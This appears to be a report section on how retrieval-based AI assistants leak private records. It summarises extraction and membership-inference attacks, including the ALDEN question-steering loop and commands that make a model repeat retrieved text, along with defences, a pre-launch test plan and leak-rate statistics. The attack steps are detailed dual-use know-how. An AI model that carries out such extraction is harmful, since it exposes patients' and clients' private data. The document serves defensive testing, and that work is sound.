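Manual review is practical only for small collections. At five minutes each, one person could check 200 redacted incident reports in about 17 hours. Checking the hospital's 1,000,000 chunks at one minute each would take more than 16,000 hours, so the hospital could check only a sample, and most identifiers the software missed would stay in the corpus.

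## Testing whether questions can draw records out

Redaction and synthetic records still leave private details in most corpora, and a permission filter can fail, so before launch the hospital has to find out what someone with an ordinary login can obtain just by asking. Researchers have built and measured extraction attacks, which make the assistant repeat its corpus, and membership inference, which reveals only whether a particular patient or document is in it. The hospital can adapt their methods for its own test.

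### Steering the search and making the model repeat

In an extraction attack, the attacker must keep steering the search towards unseen parts of the corpus, because each question returns only a few chunks. At the same time, they must get the model to repeat those chunks, because the model would normally answer the question and leave out the rest of the text.

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote messages with two parts: text on some subject, which determines what the search finds, and a command to repeat the retrieved material. They named a disease or imitated the words that usually come before a telephone number to collect a certain kind of record, and used random text from the web to collect records of any kind.

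One study sent 250 messages meant to extract records to systems that searched medical conversations or Enron emails and retrieved two results per message. When the messages contained random text and the model was GPT-3.5, the search retrieved 452 different emails out of a possible 500, and 116 of the messages made the model copy at least 20 tokens in a row. Messages about particular diseases extracted 148 medical conversations.

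The length of the command can affect both what the search retrieves and whether the model repeats it. The search compares the embedding of the whole message, so a long command makes different messages look alike and brings back the same chunks. A very short command lets the search return different chunks, but it may not make clear what the model should repeat. A command of moderate length worked best.

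Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, developed a similar attack at about the same time and studied the copying more closely. Their corpus was 1,165 Wikipedia articles too recent to be in the models' training data. On a 100-point scale of overlap with the retrieved text, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 80, the largest 90, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 99. Training a model to follow instructions added 66 points on average, so training that makes a model useful also makes it easier to exploit. Models also copied more when chunks ended at the end of a sentence, as a careful developer would split them.

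The same researchers attacked 25 customised versions of ChatGPT built by members of the public, and all but a few attempts succeeded within two questions. With 100 questions they extracted 41 per cent of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3 per cent of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). The number of questions limited how much they extracted much more than the size of the collection did.

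Zeng and colleagues also found that retrieval reduced leaks of training data. They sent 5,000 prompts to a small model trained on the Enron emails, and it revealed 245 email addresses from its training data. When the system also retrieved text from an unrelated collection, it revealed only two. When it retrieved from a different email archive instead, it revealed four addresses from the training data, but also 20 addresses and 65 telephone numbers from the archive.

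### What 250 questions collected

Random text wastes questions, because many of them bring back chunks the attacker already has. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, describe an attack that learns from each answer what to ask next:

1. The attacker starts with a few topics, such as health or telephone numbers.
2. A language model on the attacker's side writes an ordinary-looking question on one of them and adds a command to reveal the retrieved text.
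3. Software pulls the chunks and their keywords out of the answer and groups similar keywords. The size of each group gives an estimate of how common that topic is in the corpus.
4. The software picks a common topic, marking down those it has already asked about often, and adds others that are as different from it as possible.
5. The attacker's model drafts a question on each topic. The software scores the drafts and sends the best one.

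The score multiplies the estimated share of the corpus that a draft covers by its novelty, which is 1 minus its overlap with the most similar earlier question. Suppose asthma makes up 30 per cent of a medical corpus but a draft about it overlaps 80 per cent with an earlier question. It scores 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A draft about epilepsy, with a 10 per cent share and 10 per cent overlap, scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the attacker asks about epilepsy. (These figures are illustrative.)

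Lyu and colleagues sent 250 questions to each of three systems. One searched medical conversations, another Enron emails and the third synthetic financial documents, and each returned three chunks per question. They ran the older attack on the same systems for comparison. The table gives the results for the model they list as ChatGPT-4 when the attacker sought personal details.

| Measure | Attack | Medical | Email | Financial |
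|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that drew out personal details | ALDEN | 91.9% | 93.0% | 99.5% |
| Questions that drew out personal details | Zeng and colleagues | 16.6% | 27.0% | 37.5% |
| Different chunks extracted | ALDEN | 636 | 711 | 702 |
| Different chunks extracted | Zeng and colleagues | 153 | 131 | 310 |

The paper also gives total counts that include repeats, which for ALDEN range from 1,080 to 1,492. But 250 questions that retrieve three chunks each can return at most 750, so the totals must be counts of something other than whole retrieved chunks. The counts of distinct chunks are a better guide, and they come to 85 to 95 per cent of that maximum.

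The attack takes little time or money. Each question took 20 to 26 seconds, so all 250 would take less than two hours, and having a commercial model write them would cost about two cents.

These percentages describe the questions and are a poor measure of how much of a large corpus is at risk. The 636 medical chunks are about 0.3 per cent of a collection of 200,000 conversations. In the imaginary hospital, 250 questions could retrieve at most 1,250 of the 1,000,000 chunks. Retrieving the whole corpus would take at least 200,000 questions, as many as the entire staff asks in four months. A limit on questions per login would prevent that, but it would not protect an individual, because an employee who wants a neighbour's file needs only 20 chunks, which four well-aimed questions could retrieve.

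The tested systems also had no permission checks or content filters, so anyone who asked could get everything the search found. If the hospital's filter works, a clinician who runs this attack can extract only her own patients' 2,000 chunks, which she is already allowed to read. The attack would then matter mainly if someone stole her password, since the thief could collect all 2,000 chunks in as few as 400 questions. The attack matters much more for an assistant that relies on the model to withhold information from its users.

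The models were old as well. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen2 from 2024, and both are far behind what a hospital would buy today. *LeakDojo* (2026) ran extraction attacks on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, though even these are no longer the strongest available. It is hard to predict whether better models will leak more or less, because they follow instructions more faithfully, including an attacker's, but their developers also train them harder to refuse. *Loose Lips* (2026), which studied what AI agents reveal about their users in conversation, found that reasoning models leaked more than others, while smaller models often leaked more than larger ones. The finding about size runs against the trend that Qi, Zhang and colleagues saw in copying. A hospital can't settle this from published studies, so it has to test the model it intends to use, then test again when the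 supplier replaces it.

### Defences that researchers have tried

Lyu and colleagues tried four defences against ALDEN. Rewording each question before the search and re-ranking the results for variety both made little difference. Adding random noise to the stored embeddings greatly reduced the personal details that leaked, but the amount of noise needed also made the search worse. Summarising the retrieved documents before passing them to the model did not substantially reduce the number of chunks extracted.

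Other researchers disagree about summaries. Zeng and colleagues found that summaries cut leakage by about half when the attacker was collecting any data available. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and found that telling the model to summarise reduced copying in all of them. In one test on Vietnamese medical text, the copying score fell from 100 to about 4.

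Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. A summary removes most of the original wording, so it scores well when a team measures copied text. But it is meant to keep whatever is relevant to the question, including a telephone number if the question asks for one. When Zeng and colleagues aimed their attack at personal details in emails, summarising slightly increased the number of details that leaked. The hospital can expect summaries to prevent someone from copying whole letters, but they may still reveal a diagnosis.

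A minimum similarity score was the strongest defence in the benchmark. The search normally returns its closest chunks even if none is close, and attackers exploit this with random or artificial text. Requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 removed many of these results, which typically scored around 0.2. Attacks using natural questions on the right subject scored around 0.4 and mostly got through. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all attacks, but the search then missed much of what legitimate users needed.

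One attack in the benchmark calculates its wording from embeddings, and it worked well only when the attacker had the same embedding model as the target. The live medical chatbot described earlier sent the name of its embedding model to every visitor, so an attacker would have known which model to use.

Even so, attacks have kept improving. *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026) presents an attack that changes its questions word by word using a fixed procedure, without a language model to write them. It needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier attacks to extract half of a corpus. It outperformed rival attacks on four of five systems with active defences, with extraction rates of 50.7 to 96.3 per cent.

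### Questions that look innocent

A command to repeat everything is easy to recognise, and in the benchmark a language model that screened incoming questions blocked most of the attacks that used one. The screening failed against IKEA, an attack that never tells the assistant to copy anything and uses only questions that an interested user could have asked. The attacker starts with a list of topics the corpus is likely to cover and asks a normal question about one of them. If the answer is informative, the attacker moves on to related topics, and if the assistant refuses or cannot answer, the attacker moves away from that topic.

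The tradeoff is that the attacker recovers little of the exact wording. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical collections, IKEA's answers scored 0.2 and 2 out of 100 for copied text, while an attack with an explicit command scored 53 and 99. But IKEA's questions still reached about 16 and 24 different records for every 100 the search returned. A paraphrase may be a minor loss when the text is a copyrighted novel, but "she takes warfarin after a clot" reveals as much about Maria Keller as the letter does.

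Someone collecting paraphrases has to work out which parts came from the records, because the model mixes in general knowledge. In *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this by putting the same question to the target system and to an ordinary model with no access to the records. Software then compares each sentence of the target's answer with the closest sentence in the ordinary model's answer. A sentence with a close match is probably general knowledge, and one without a match probably came from a record.

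Similarity alone can mislead because "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" have nearly the same embedding. A second model checks whether the matched sentences agree or contradict each other, and the software raises or lowers the score accordingly. A small classifier makes the final decision.

The method identified 93.55 per cent of the private content in answers from a medical system, 95.65 per cent in answers from Enron emails, and 80 per cent in answers from a collection on mixed subjects. Searching the answers for recognisable formats, such as telephone numbers, found about 60 per cent of the private content in the first two and 40 per cent in the third. These are percentages of the private content in the answers, so they don't show how much of each collection was extracted. The test was small, with 30 questions per collection, some of which were used to train the classifier. The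 medical score would correspond to 29 correct sentences out of 31.

### Systems that search a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as separate relationships, such as a patient's appointment at a clinic, so an attacker does not have to pick them out of a long letter. In *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) sent 250 questions to each of three systems, two that searched graphs and one that searched plain text. In the test on Enron emails with the model Qwen-Turbo, answers from Microsoft's GraphRAG revealed 74 per cent of the relationships that its search retrieved, compared with 6 per cent for the plain-text system. The attack also collected 727 personal details from the graph and 48 from plain text.

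The comparison somewhat favours the attack on the graph, because both systems received a command designed to extract lists of entities and relationships. A different command might have extracted more from the plain system. On medical conversations, where the attacker wanted whole cases, the two leaked about equally, at 201 and 207. The graph systems revealed very little of the original wording. Most of the text they repeated came from descriptions that a language model wrote when it built the graph, which can still contain private information.

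In the medical test, a general request to repeat the context revealed less than 1 per cent of the retrieved entities, while a more specific one revealed 69 per cent. A tester who tries a single command and sees nothing has therefore learned very little. Asking more questions also exposed more of the medical graph, from about 5 per cent of all its entities after 50 questions to over 27 per cent after 250. Telling the model to protect sensitive data barely reduced the leaks.

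*GraphSteal* (2026) reports that ordinary-looking questions can rebuild much of a graph, with two limits. The search returns only its top results, so it misses weaker links, and an entity with too many links may not fit in the prompt. The rebuilt graph would be missing links for a doctor who appears in thousands of records, but probably not for a patient with 20 chunks.

An attacker can also build a graph of what has leaked so far, even if the target only searches plain text. *Connect the Dots* (2026) uses this graph to find gaps in what the attacker has learned. In its example, the attacker has learned about a storage fault from a collection of troubleshooting notes but hasn't seen the fix, so they ask for it next. An attacker could use the same approach on a security team's assistant, asking about known flaws one at a time to find those with no recorded fix.

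### Finding out whether someone is in the records

Membership inference requires the assistant to reveal only whether a person has a record. Someone can lose a job or a marriage if the assistant confirms that they are a patient of an addiction or HIV clinic, and confirming that a bank has an investigation file on a client may disclose the existence of a suspicious activity report.

A system's answers can indicate whether material is in its corpus. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that a system tends to answer more accurately and consistently when the material is there. When it isn't, the model gives general information, invents something or says that it doesn't know.

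Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, turn this difference into a score. Their attacker already has a copy of the document and wants to know whether the system has it too. A language model writes five detailed questions about different parts of the document, each with a short summary in front to help the search find it. Software splits every answer into separate statements and uses another model to check whether the document supports any of them. The score is

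(answers with a supported statement − answers that say "I don't know") / number of questions.

If four of the five answers contain a supported statement and one is a refusal, the score is (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6. For an absent document, one lucky guess and four refusals would give (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6. The attacker chooses a cut-off between these two scores.

The cut-off balances the true positive rate, which is the share of documents in the corpus that the attack detects, against the false positive rate, which is the share of absent documents that it wrongly reports as present. With Llama 3.1 8B and a collection of scientific papers, the attack had a true positive rate of 79.5 per cent at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. A stricter cut-off lowered these to 62.3 and 1 per cent. Across four small models and three collections, the true positive rate, at the same 5 per cent false positive rate,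 ranged from 45 to 97 per cent. When Nguyen and colleagues turned retrieval off, the attack did no better than guessing, so the signal came from the corpus.

How much a positive result means depends on how likely the person was to be in the corpus beforehand. Take rates of 80 per cent true positives and 5 per cent false positives, close to the result for scientific papers. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 people, of whom 10 are patients of the clinic. The attack flags 8 of the 10, but it also flags about 50 of the other 990. By Bayes' rule,

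P(in corpus | positive) = (0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14.

Now suppose the employer already has good reason for suspicion, and half of the candidates are patients:

P(in corpus | positive) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94.

The attack is therefore very good at confirming a suspicion, which is what a jealous partner or a hostile colleague usually wants, but poor at finding patients in a large group. An employer who acted on the results of such a search would be wrong about six out of seven people flagged, and those six would suffer for an illness they don't have. The stricter cut-off raises the share of correct matches from 14 per cent to about 39 per cent.

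Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the document. In a hospital, few people do, though a former husband might have an old discharge letter. They also used public scientific texts, each with distinctive content, whereas many clinic letters resemble one another. But medical records contain names, so a neighbour with no document and no special method can ask when Maria Keller's next appointment is and compare the reply with the one for an invented name.

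The defences tested left most of the signal in place. Adding random noise to the output reduced the attack's accuracy the most, from 0.99 to 0.91 on one collection (0.5 is guessing). As a detector, GPT-4 recognised only 6 per cent of the attack questions on that collection. Another detector, Mirabel, caught 99 per cent on the scientific papers but also flagged 88 per cent of innocent questions, which would mean about 44,000 false alarms a month at the imaginary hospital. A permission filter avoids the problem if it removes the record before the model sees it and the assistant replies exactly as it would for someone with no record.

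### A test plan

The hospital can test all this before launch with invented records, so that no real patient's details are at risk. It should use a separate copy of the system with the same model, settings, filters and caches. In the live system, an invented patient could be given an appointment or a bill, and a clinician might mistake an invented allergy for a real one.

**Testers should seed the corpus with false records.** Each record should look like a genuine letter, so that the search treats it normally, but contain a few facts that no model could guess. If the assistant reports that a seeded patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, it may have guessed a common dose, but a figure of 3.7 mg must have come from the letter. Some facts should be ones that redaction software won't recognise as identifiers, such as an unusual hobby. Testers should put these records in every kind of source and on both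 sides of every permission boundary, including sources that the assistant is not supposed to search.

**Testers create an account for each role.** They write down in advance which seeds each account is allowed to access. Suppose one seed is an HIV clinic letter that gives the dose for an invented patient, Tomas Varga. His treating clinician should be able to get the dose from the assistant, but a clinician on another ward, a billing clerk, a researcher and a clinician who handed over his care an hour ago should not. The permitted cases need checking too, because an assistant that refused every question would otherwise get a perfect score.

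**Testers should vary their questions and keep asking.** They should start with ordinary questions close to a seed's subject, since most accidental leaks will begin that way. They can then ask for the record by name, add a command to repeat the retrieved text, and try a series of innocent questions that approach the same fact from different angles. Some questions should come late in a long conversation, because *Loose Lips* found that models leaked more as conversations went on. At least one series per role should adapt to the answers, as ALDEN does, and include at least 250 questions.

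Models also vary their answers, so one safe reply doesn't show that a question is safe. If a question draws out a record one time in 20, five attempts will all produce safe replies 77 per cent of the time. It takes about 60 attempts to bring that chance below 5 per cent. As an illustration, a basic test with six accounts, 40 seeds, four kinds of question and five attempts at each has 4,800 questions, which a script can send. The testers can save the 60 attempts for the records that would do the most damage if exposed.

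**Decide beforehand what counts as a leak.** Researchers often measure copied text. *LeakDojo*, for example, counts a leak when an answer reproduces more than half of a retrieved chunk's words in the same order. By that standard, an assistant that replied "Mr Varga has HIV" would have leaked nothing. The hospital needs a broader definition:

| What leaks | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| A forbidden chunk reaches the model, even if the answer omits it | Compare the chunk numbers in the log with the account's permissions |
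| Copied text | Software compares the answer with the seeded record |
| A fact in other words | A person or a second model checks the answer against a list of the seed's facts |
| The existence of a record | Compare the replies about seeded people with those about people left out |

The first row is the most useful test of the permission filter because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. Qi, Sahu and colleagues likewise score the search and the answer separately, since an attack can succeed at one and fail at the other. A single forbidden chunk in a prompt means the filter has failed, and the testers should find the cause before they try anything else. A reply that repeats a name from the tester's question does not count as a leak unless it also confirms something about the person.

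For the last row, the testers can write 100 fake letters and put only 50 of them in the corpus. They then ask the same questions about all 100 from an account that isn't allowed to read any of them. Someone who sees only the replies, including their response times and citations, tries to sort the letters into the two groups. If that person sorts well over half correctly, the assistant is revealing who has a record. A bank can do the same with pairs of invented clients who are identical except that one has an investigation file. It should do this only inside the test copy, so that nobody files a false report with the authorities.

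The testers should rerun the plan whenever the hospital changes the model, the embedding model or the way it copies permissions. At the end, they can delete the seeded patients using the hospital's procedure for real patients, then search every store for the 3.7 mg dose. The procedure would also have missed Maria Keller's data in any store where the dose still appears.

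## How often records leak in practice

Nobody appears to have published how often a working assistant in a hospital, a bank or a security team gives real records to the wrong people. Tests with invented records show only whether an assistant can leak. Incident reports, company surveys and laboratory studies each lack some of the information needed to calculate a rate.

### What a rate has to count

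The leak rate is the share of questions whose answers contain something the asker was not entitled to see:

leak rate = questions with a leak / all questions

Defining a leak is harder than counting the questions, which the assistant's log lists. If a leak means showing people files they don't have permission to open, Copilot's leak rate is zero whenever the software works, even at a bank where 11,985 employees can open a merger file they don't need. Under the bank's own rule about who needs the file, Copilot leaks each time one of those employees gets a passage from it. The bank should count leaks by its own rule, because the permissions may be wrong.

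The organisation also has to decide whether to count forbidden material when the search retrieves it or only when it reaches an answer. Suppose that in one month the imaginary hospital's search passes one forbidden chunk to the model on 500 of the 50,000 questions, and the chunk's content appears in 100 of the answers. The hospital could report that 1 per cent of questions retrieved something forbidden, or that 0.2 per cent of answers leaked. Researchers differ on this too. *PrivacyBench* counted conversations in which an assistant revealed a secret, whereas Thornton counted questions that retrieved a forbidden item, whether or not the model repeated it.

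The count of leaks is the most difficult part, because somebody has to notice each one.

### Incidents by cause

In October 2026 Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore alerted 3,182 patients that an employee had uploaded their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the file was a spreadsheet covering admissions and treatment between May and September. It may have included names, medical record numbers, medications and the names of staff who provided care. The hospital discovered the upload in an internal review, told the employee to delete the conversation and the file, and asked the company behind the tool to delete the data.

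This exposure was serious, but it was not a retrieval leak, because the employee already had the spreadsheet and no assistant had searched the hospital's records to produce it. Even a perfect permission filter on the hospital's own assistant would not have prevented it.

Two other health organisations reported similar cases. Loma Linda University Health (2026) gave notice that a file from an approved research study had gone to an outside AI platform by mistake on 25 May. The file contained medical record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic details. The HIPAA Journal's report on the case doesn't give the number of patients. At Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, a physician entered information from more than 100 patient records into OpenEvidence, a tool that searches the medical literature, and the organisation blocked access to it. ICT&health's *Hospital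 blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) describes the dispute that followed. OpenEvidence retrieves published evidence, so the exposure came from the details entered with the question rather than from retrieval.

Uploads may fall as retrieval leaks rise. A hospital that gives its staff an approved assistant leaves them less reason to paste records into a public one, so it might have fewer uploads but more retrieval leaks, a difference that a combined total would hide.

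The table sorts these and earlier cases by cause.

| Cause | Cases | Known extent | Did an assistant's search give a record to the wrong person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff put data into an outside tool | Johns Hopkins Bayview, Loma Linda, Monument Health | 3,182 patients; no published number; more than 100 records | No |
| Website or database left open | The patient chatbot that Madrid-García and Rujas audited; My Jedai | The 1,000 most recent conversations; more than 500 people | No, outsiders could read the stored text directly |
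| A rule failed | Copilot's sensitivity labels, early 2026 | No published number | No, according to Microsoft, because users saw only what they could already read |
| Planted instruction | EchoLeak and ReLeak | No known victims | Only in researchers' demonstrations |
| Permissions too wide | Unnamed Copilot customers | No count | Yes, according to press reports |

Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that Weill Cornell Medicine learned on 6 September that patient information had been used improperly in AI research. Unlike the causes above, this case concerns what researchers may do with records, and it would be a problem even if no model ever repeated one.

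Only the last row of the table closely matches the definition of a leak, and it has the weakest evidence. That evidence consists of a press report that named no company and cases for which a security vendor gave no count.

None of the named organisations is a bank, and none of the cases involves a security team's vulnerability records. This is weak evidence that assistants in those fields leak less, because their leaks are less likely to become public. US hospitals must notify the government and the press when a breach affects 500 or more patients, and the health department publishes a list of these breaches. A list of unpatched servers contains no personal data, so privacy law generally doesn't require its owner to disclose a leak. If an assistant gave a trader a merger valuation, the bank would normally handle the matter privately. The Copilot faults could have affected organisations in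 any of the three fields.

### Why a wrongful answer stays hidden

The 500-patient threshold also affects which hospital cases become public. Hospitals report smaller breaches to the health department once a year, and these don't appear on the public list. A single uploaded spreadsheet can expose enough patients to pass the threshold, whereas a search assistant usually exposes one or two at a time.

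Many answers that are leaks by the definition above would not count as breaches under HIPAA. The law makes an exception when an employee sees a record unintentionally, in good faith and in the course of the job, provided nobody misuses it afterwards. If the clinician asks about Maria Keller and receives a line from Martin Keller's file, the hospital may well conclude that it has nothing to report.

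The hospital can't reach any conclusion about a leak until someone reports it. The patient never sees the assistant's answer, so can't report it. The clinician may not realise that a line came from the wrong file, because the answer reads smoothly and doesn't look like a chart she shouldn't have opened. If she does realise, reporting it takes time and may raise questions about why she asked. An employee who asked about a neighbour out of curiosity has good reason to keep quiet.

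Hospitals have software that detects improper access to patient records. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, it alerts the privacy office when someone tries to open one of the almost 6 million patient records inappropriately, according to the institution's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018). In January 2023, Beacon Health System in Indiana discovered that an employee had opened the records of 3,117 patients without a work reason, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Employee of Beacon Health System Impermissibly Accessed 3,100 Patients Records*.

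Such monitoring depends on a log that links each opened chart to a named employee. If an assistant reads charts through its own account, the log names only the assistant. The hospital can restore the link by also sending the monitoring system the assistant's own log, which records who asked each question and the numbers of the chunks it read.

Without that, reports from staff say little about the true number. Suppose the assistant gives 100 wrongful answers in a month. Staff recognise 10 per cent of them as wrong and report 20 per cent of the ones they recognise (illustrative figures). The privacy office can then expect to hear of

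100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.

If 100 leaks happen in a month and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reaching the office, the chance that the office hears of none is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. A hospital that has heard of no leaks in its first month could therefore easily have had dozens.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys cover many organisations, but they mostly measure worries or breaches that have already been found. The security company CoreView reported in July 2026 that 66 per cent of enterprises had delayed or cancelled Copilot because they feared it would expose confidential SharePoint files. CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* bases this figure on a survey of 279 decision-makers in IT, security or infrastructure, 86 per cent of them in the United States. Technology firms made up 28 per cent of the sample, healthcare 19 per cent and finance 14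 per cent.

Even if these 279 people were a random sample, the figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. CoreView also sells a product for cleaning up SharePoint permissions, and its chief executive recommends it in the same announcement. The figure could still be right. Delaying Copilot until somebody has reviewed the permissions is sensible, but an organisation that has not switched Copilot on cannot provide data on how often it leaks records.

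Another of the survey's figures measures worry about leaks rather than how often they happen. CoreView says that 73 per cent are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) instead reports that, of the organisations that had delayed or cancelled Copilot, 73 per cent did so for fear of such exposure.

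CoreView also found that 73 per cent of top executives reported delaying or cancelling Copilot, compared with 60 per cent of managers. It suggests that executives have the clearest view of the risk, but whether a company postponed Copilot doesn't depend on the rank of the person answering. The executives may have worked for different sorts of company, or some managers may not have known about a delay. The most useful result for judging the risk is that 63 per cent of organisations postpone or limit their reviews of who has access to what, because the reviews take too long. Permissions that nobody reviews are likely to be wrong, though the survey doesn't measure how often an assistant then passes on a file.

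The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducts a yearly study of actual data breaches, which IBM sponsors and analyses. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) reports that more than 20 per cent of the organisations studied had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, up from 13 per cent the year before (IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025)).

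All 602 organisations in the 2026 study had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The 20 per cent is therefore a share of breached organisations, and the share among all organisations must be lower unless all of them were breached. The rise from 13 per cent may partly reflect that more companies now have AI applications to attack. The breaches ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The Bayview spreadsheet would only just have been large enough to be included, and the study would not have counted an assistant showing one patient's diagnosis to one clerk.

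The causes also differ from those of retrieval leaks. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27 per cent of the AI breaches, and misconfigured cloud services for another 27 per cent. These are more like the open databases and websites in the table above than a search that returns the wrong chunk.

The study's best-known figure is about access controls. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says that 92 per cent of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls. That proves little until we know how many of the others lacked them. The same article says that only 40 per cent of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, which allows a rough comparison:

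| | Used AI access controls | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, out of 602 | 241 | 361 |
| Had an AI breach | about 10 | about 110 |
| Share | 4% | 30% |

On these figures, organisations without controls were about seven times as likely to have had an AI breach. This is some of the better evidence that access controls help, but the ratio is probably too high. Organisations may have been asked separately about "proper" controls and controls of any kind. An organisation that has just had a breach is also likely to judge that its controls were not proper, whatever it thought before. Companies that control access to their AI also tend to be careful in other ways.

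TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier, ungoverned AI creates new risks* reports from the same IBM study that "shadow AI", or tools staff use without approval, featured in 43 per cent of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share. This suggests that uploads like the one at Bayview are common, but it doesn't measure leaks from approved assistants. TechDefused's *Microsoft urges unified data security as generative AI reshapes risk landscape* reports that 32 per cent of data security incidents involve generative AI, according to Microsoft, which sells both the assistant and the software for protecting data from it.

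AI's share of incidents can rise even if the number of AI incidents stays the same. If a company has 100 incidents a year and 32 involve AI, preventing half of the other 68 would raise AI's share to 48 per cent.

Security vendors also publish counts of files that too many employees can open. These counts measure what could leak. In the earlier merger file example, the same 11,985 people could open the file in both cases, but the bank could expect one unwanted reader every eight years in one case and one a month in the other.

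### Why laboratory rates do not carry over

Laboratory studies have what the incidents and surveys lack, a known number of questions and a careful count of what came out. But most of them chose questions that were likely to cause leaks. ALDEN, the attack that learns from each answer, drew out personal details with 92 to 99.5 per cent of its questions in the tests described earlier, on systems with no permission checks. That is the success rate of an attack, and a hospital's overall rate depends on how many of its questions are attacks:

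leak rate = (share of ordinary questions × their leak rate) + (share of attack questions × their leak rate)

Suppose ordinary questions cause one leak in every 10,000, or five in a month of 50,000 questions. If one employee spends two hours sending 250 attack questions and 92 per cent succeed, that adds 230 leaks and raises the monthly rate from 0.01 to 0.47 per cent (all figures except the attack's success rate are illustrative). Including a rare event of this size makes the monthly average a poor description of both an ordinary month and the attack.

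Studies of ordinary questions are closer to daily use, but their results vary too much for a hospital to estimate its own leak rate from them. Thornton's rates alone ranged from 8.5 to 95 per cent, depending on the documents, and each hospital has its own records, staff and filter.

Medical researchers have mostly measured how accurate retrieval systems are rather than how often they leak records. *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 70 studies of medical systems that use retrieval, of which 69 assessed accuracy and only two addressed privacy. One of the two removed details that identified patients or doctors from its documents. The other, which screened patients for clinical trials, put several layers of protection around a commercial model. The review describes no measurement of how often private information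 got past these safeguards.

The omission is reasonable for many of the 70, since a system that searches guidelines or published papers has no patient records to expose. But at least three searched patients' notes to identify a disease or match people with trials. Their accuracy scores don't measure whether answers went to the right person.

*Assessment of Memorization, Prompt Inference, and Retrieval Risks in Healthcare Large Language Models* (Akande, Ijiga, Bamigwojo and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitive phrases in 3.0 per cent of retrievals with GPT-4. The rates were lower for three specialised medical models, at 1.6 per cent for MedPaLM, 1.4 per cent for BioBERT and 1.2 per cent for ClinicalBERT. Only GPT-4 exceeded the 2 per cent limit the researchers had set. They used artificial test material and clinical text with the identifying details removed.

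The 3.0 per cent figure counts sensitive phrases regardless of who is asking, so multiplying it by the hospital's 50,000 monthly questions would not show that 1,500 leaks occur each month. When the clinician asks about Maria Keller's warfarin dose, the correct answer is a sensitive phrase. An assistant that answered every clinician correctly and leaked nothing could score close to 100 per cent on such a measure.

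The comparison between models is also weak. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT date from 2019 and are built to analyse text, for example by labelling the diseases in a note. They don't write answers as GPT-4 does, so their lower scores don't make them safer assistants. MedPaLM does write answers, so its 1.6 per cent is the only meaningful comparison with GPT-4. MedPaLM and GPT-4 are both several generations old, and neither figure can be used to predict what a model bought today would do.

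The measured rate is also less certain when there are few retrievals. If GPT-4 had produced six sensitive phrases in 200 retrievals (an illustrative count), the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 1.1 to 6.4 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below the 2 per cent limit.

According to ICT&health, a study in the medical journal JAMA examined 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. The study sorted the questions by purpose, such as treatment or diagnosis. Nobody has published a count of how many contained details that should not have been included.

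### How a hospital can limit its own rate

A hospital can estimate its own leak rate without waiting for a published one. It takes a random sample of real questions, checks each answer against what the asker was entitled to see, and counts the leaks. Finding none limits how high the rate is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

If the true leak rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance that n checks find no leak is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

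(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n.

When checks find no leaks, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate the upper limit on the leak rate, dividing 3 by the number of checks. With no leaks in 3,000 checks, the limit is about 0.1 per cent, so the hospital could still have as many as 50 leaks in its 50,000 monthly questions. To bring the limit down to one leak a month, or 1 in 50,000 questions, it would need about 150,000 checks with no leaks.

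| Answers checked | Leaks found | Upper limit on the leak rate | Upper limit per 50,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% | 79 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | 105 |
| 150,000 | 0 | 0.002% | 1 |

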